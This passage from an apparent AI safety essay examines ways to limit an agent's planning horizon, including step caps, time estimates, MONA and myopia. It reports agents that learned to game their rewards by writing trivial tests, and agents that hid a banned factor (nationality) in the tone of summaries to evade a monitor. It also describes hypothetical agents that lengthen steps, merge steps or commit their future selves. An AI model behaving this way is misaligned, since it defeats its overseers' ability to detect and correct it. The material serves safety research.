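If longer steps can extend an agent's reach or its objective horizon, overseers need to know how long the steps are. Some designs make this easy. When a jumpy model takes the length of the jump as an input, overseers can read the length from that input. For an option with a termination function β, they can calculate how long it is likely to last if they know which states it will pass through.

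Averages can still be misleading. Suppose an agent has an option to send a question and wait for the reply. Nine times out of ten the reply takes an hour, and the other time it takes 91 hours. The average is ten hours, which is not close to either.

A model that jumps between learned events may not record time. It might predict that "the parts have arrived" follows "order the parts" without representing whether this takes a day or a month. Overseers could not tell from a plan of five such events alone how far ahead it extends.

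They could time each step as the agent carries it out, but this doesn't work for an agent that makes a new plan at every tick and never finishes a step. They could instead use recordings of past behaviour to check how long the model's predicted states usually took to appear. This would give a rough estimate for familiar situations, but it would help little with plans unlike anything in the recordings.

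Holtman, whose short-horizon agent plans N time steps ahead, answered a reader who had pointed out that people don't plan in equal time steps. "I will go to the store" is one thought, but it covers a large and unpredictable number of actions.

Holtman's answer was to treat such chunks of action as a way of approximating a plan made of very small time steps. The designer first sets the time step to something tiny, such as a millisecond. A chunk is then a policy that runs until it signals that it has finished, much like an option. For each chunk, the agent learns three things:

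- the probability of each state in which the chunk might end;
- the probability of each length of time it might take;
- the reward it is likely to collect on the way.

The planner chains chunks together and cuts off each imagined future when its estimated duration reaches N. If N is 60,000 milliseconds, for example, a plan could contain four fifteen-second chunks or sixty one-second chunks, and it would cover about a minute either way. The length is approximate because some imagined futures will run slightly longer than N and others slightly shorter.

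Without time estimates, the planner can't apply its limit even roughly. Holtman conceded that someone might build a system that predicts where a chunk ends but not how long it takes, and that his design would not work with it. But he thought a system could learn to predict how long chunks take fairly easily, because the agent's records of past observations can include timestamps.

### Limits in other units

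Holtman's version limits predicted time but not the number of chunks, which removes the main incentive to lengthen steps. In the corridor with two rewards, an agent that may plan only 12 ticks ahead cannot plan as far as the larger reward in cell 24, however long its steps are.

A learner could still gain by underestimating time. If its model treated a six-tick step as lasting three ticks, a plan limited to 12 ticks would actually reach cell 24. Whether training encourages this depends on how the time estimates are trained. If they are trained only on timestamps, training corrects estimates that are too low. If they are trained on the reward the planner collects, an estimate that is too low can increase that reward. A designer who keeps the highest-scoring of several versions of the agent might also pick one that underestimates time, without knowing why it scored so well.

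The designer could instead keep the step cap and add a ceiling on how long each step may last. With at most H steps of at most m ticks each,

$$\text{reach} \le H \times m.$$

An agent with four steps and a ceiling of five ticks per step can look only as far as cell 20, so it takes the smaller reward. With a ceiling of six, it can reach cell 24. A learner has an incentive to lengthen its steps up to the ceiling if something valuable lies within reach, so designers should choose H and m by asking whether they would accept an agent that plans the full H × m ticks ahead.

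Harutyunyan and colleagues assumed that no option can run forever, and noted that designers can ensure this with a similar ceiling, which stops each option after a maximum number of ticks. But the bound on reach holds only if the ceiling applies to the steps the agent imagines. An agent that must stop and choose again every six ticks could still use a model that predicts a hundred ticks ahead.

The ceiling also does not limit how long an agent pursues one course of action. When an option reaches the ceiling, the agent can choose it again. A language-model agent whose commands may run for at most a minute could start a background program that runs for days.

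By contrast, a penalty for each tick before the task ends doesn't depend on how the agent divides its time into steps. Suppose the corridor has no disturbances and the agent loses c for each cell it crosses. The smaller reward is worth 1 − 3c and the larger one 10 − 24c, whether the agent takes one-cell or six-cell steps. The larger reward is better as long as c is below about 0.43.

If the agent also has a cap of four steps, it still gains by taking longer ones. With a charge of c = 0.1 per cell, it can earn 0.7 with one-cell steps and 7.6 with six-cell steps. The charge makes distant rewards less attractive, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it. If the larger reward were 100 instead of 10, the charge would have to exceed 4.7 per cell before the agent preferred the smaller one. A charge on time also rewards an agent for rushing or for stopping before the task is done.

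### Limiting the reward instead of the plan

Farquhar and colleagues left planning alone and limited which rewards can influence each action. The name of their method, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow, so an action can earn credit for setting up rewards later on. MONA adjusts the action at step i to increase only

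$$r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i.$$

The first term is the agent's immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The agent can therefore learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why those actions are a good idea. The overseer may spend hours researching an action before approving it, but she must not try it out and base her approval on the results, because then the agent could again earn credit for strategies that nobody understands.

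In the programming task mentioned earlier, the agent first wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases even if they weren't thorough. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that almost any program would pass. For example, a test might check only that an empty list gives zero, and a program that always returns zero would pass it. The agent trained this way scored higher on its own tests than the one trained with MONA, but worse on tests the researchers had held back.

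In another task, the agent summarized an invented loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

Ordinary training still produced an agent that scored almost perfectly. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's decisions changed too. The agent trained with MONA scored about 70 percent, the highest score possible without using nationality.

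The comparison is fairly clean because both agents received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a partial replication, confirms the original contrast in the grid world where an agent can block a camera. It also tests learned approval signals in place of the original ones. Agents trained with these signals did not go back to blocking the camera, but they had also not learned the task well, so the result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

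Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA's limit on the reward signal to make agents earn less reward than they would with ordinary training, since they can't discover strategies that look pointless to the overseer. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that surprised human experts. Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner, one of the method's designers, doubted that this was a good example. Commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it, so a strong human player might well have approved of it.

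### What counts as one step under MONA?

MONA removes the incentive for schemes that span several steps, so its protection depends on how much an agent can do in one step. In the interview with Filan, Lindner said that designers should choose the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan they couldn't recover from. For a research agent that would otherwise work for a day before anyone judged the result, he suggested steps of perhaps an hour. In an online discussion of MONA for agents that use a computer, one participant said that if a single action was as small as a click, each step should include perhaps a hundred actions.

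If the agent could decide where its steps end, it could undo this protection. Suppose that in the programming task, thorough tests earn 1.0 and easy ones 0.8, because the overseer slightly prefers thorough tests. The program then earns 0.7 if the tests were thorough and 1.0 if they were easy.

With two separate steps, training favours thorough tests, which score 1.0, over easy ones, which score 0.8. If the agent writes the tests and the program in a single step, thorough tests lead to a total of 1.7 and easy ones to 1.8, so training favours the easy tests. The agent would also have a reason to merge the steps, because one merged step scores more than either step alone.

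A step cap has the same weakness, because a limit that counts steps restrains an agent only if someone else decides how long each step is. MONA's designers decide this, and an overseer could also refuse to approve merged steps. But MONA would not restrain a language-model agent that was free to put a whole scheme into one script, unless its overseer understood the script.

Within a step, the agent can still look for ways to cheat. In some runs, the programming agent wrote a separate rule for each test case to return the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. Lindner argued that people can detect and fix such tricks more easily when the tricks fit into one step, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead people.

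MONA also has an intermediate version, in which the agent optimises its reward over the next M steps. Its objective horizon is M times the length of a step, so the same question about units applies here. A larger M usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to exploit its reward, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small problem in which an agent that optimises one step gets a total of 91, while an agent that optimises two gets −91. The first agent happens to take the path that leads to a higher reward later.

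The approval signal can bring back a long objective horizon even if the steps stay short. If the overseer's judgement perfectly matched the reward that an ideal agent would later collect, MONA would produce the same behaviour as ideal long-term training. The researchers saw a version of this in the loan task when they passed each summary to a fixed copy of the agent and scored the copy's decision, instead of asking whether the summary looked useful. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again.

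Filan described a subtler way for this to happen. Suppose an agent sets up a complicated group of companies that will make large profits through fraud. An overseer who doesn't foresee the profits has no special reason to approve the plan, and one who foresees both the profits and the fraud will refuse. But an overseer who can tell that the plan will make money, without knowing how, may approve it for that reason. Lindner agreed that this could happen, for instance if overseers relied on a prediction market, but thought it unlikely if the overseer imagines the consequences herself.

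### Short-sighted training and long-sighted reasoning

All these limits apply to what an agent plans or what it is rewarded for. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that neither determines how the agent ends up reasoning. Its central example is an agent with a button that earns it 1 point now but loses it 10 points in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode should always press the button.

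One reason it might not is that it expects its earlier selves to reason as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too, and it starts the episode 10 points down. If it holds back, they probably held back as well. It therefore does better by 9 points in the current episode when it doesn't press, even though it cares nothing about the next one. (In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, short-sighted agents sometimes cooperated with their future selves in a similar game, though for reasons to do with how they were trained.)

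The agent might also be unsure what time it is. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent that exists after time step 1,000. If an agent thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is already past that step, it expects to lose more from pressing than the 1 point it would gain.

Or the agent may have a different goal from the one its designers intended. An agent whose only aim at each moment is to avoid pressing the button is short-sighted, but it behaves just like one that is saving points for later.

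These are thought experiments, and the first two require an agent that reasons about copies of itself or its own place in time. A shorter step or a tighter cap wouldn't help much, because the agent only has to draw a conclusion about the present, which takes no long plan.

A more ordinary problem is that a short action can have lasting effects. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might use a single step to commit its future selves to a course that serves its goals. Their training gives it no incentive to do this, but doesn't prevent it. Signing a ten-year contract takes a few seconds, so limiting the length of each step wouldn't stop the agent from doing it. Designers would have to limit what the agent is allowed to sign.
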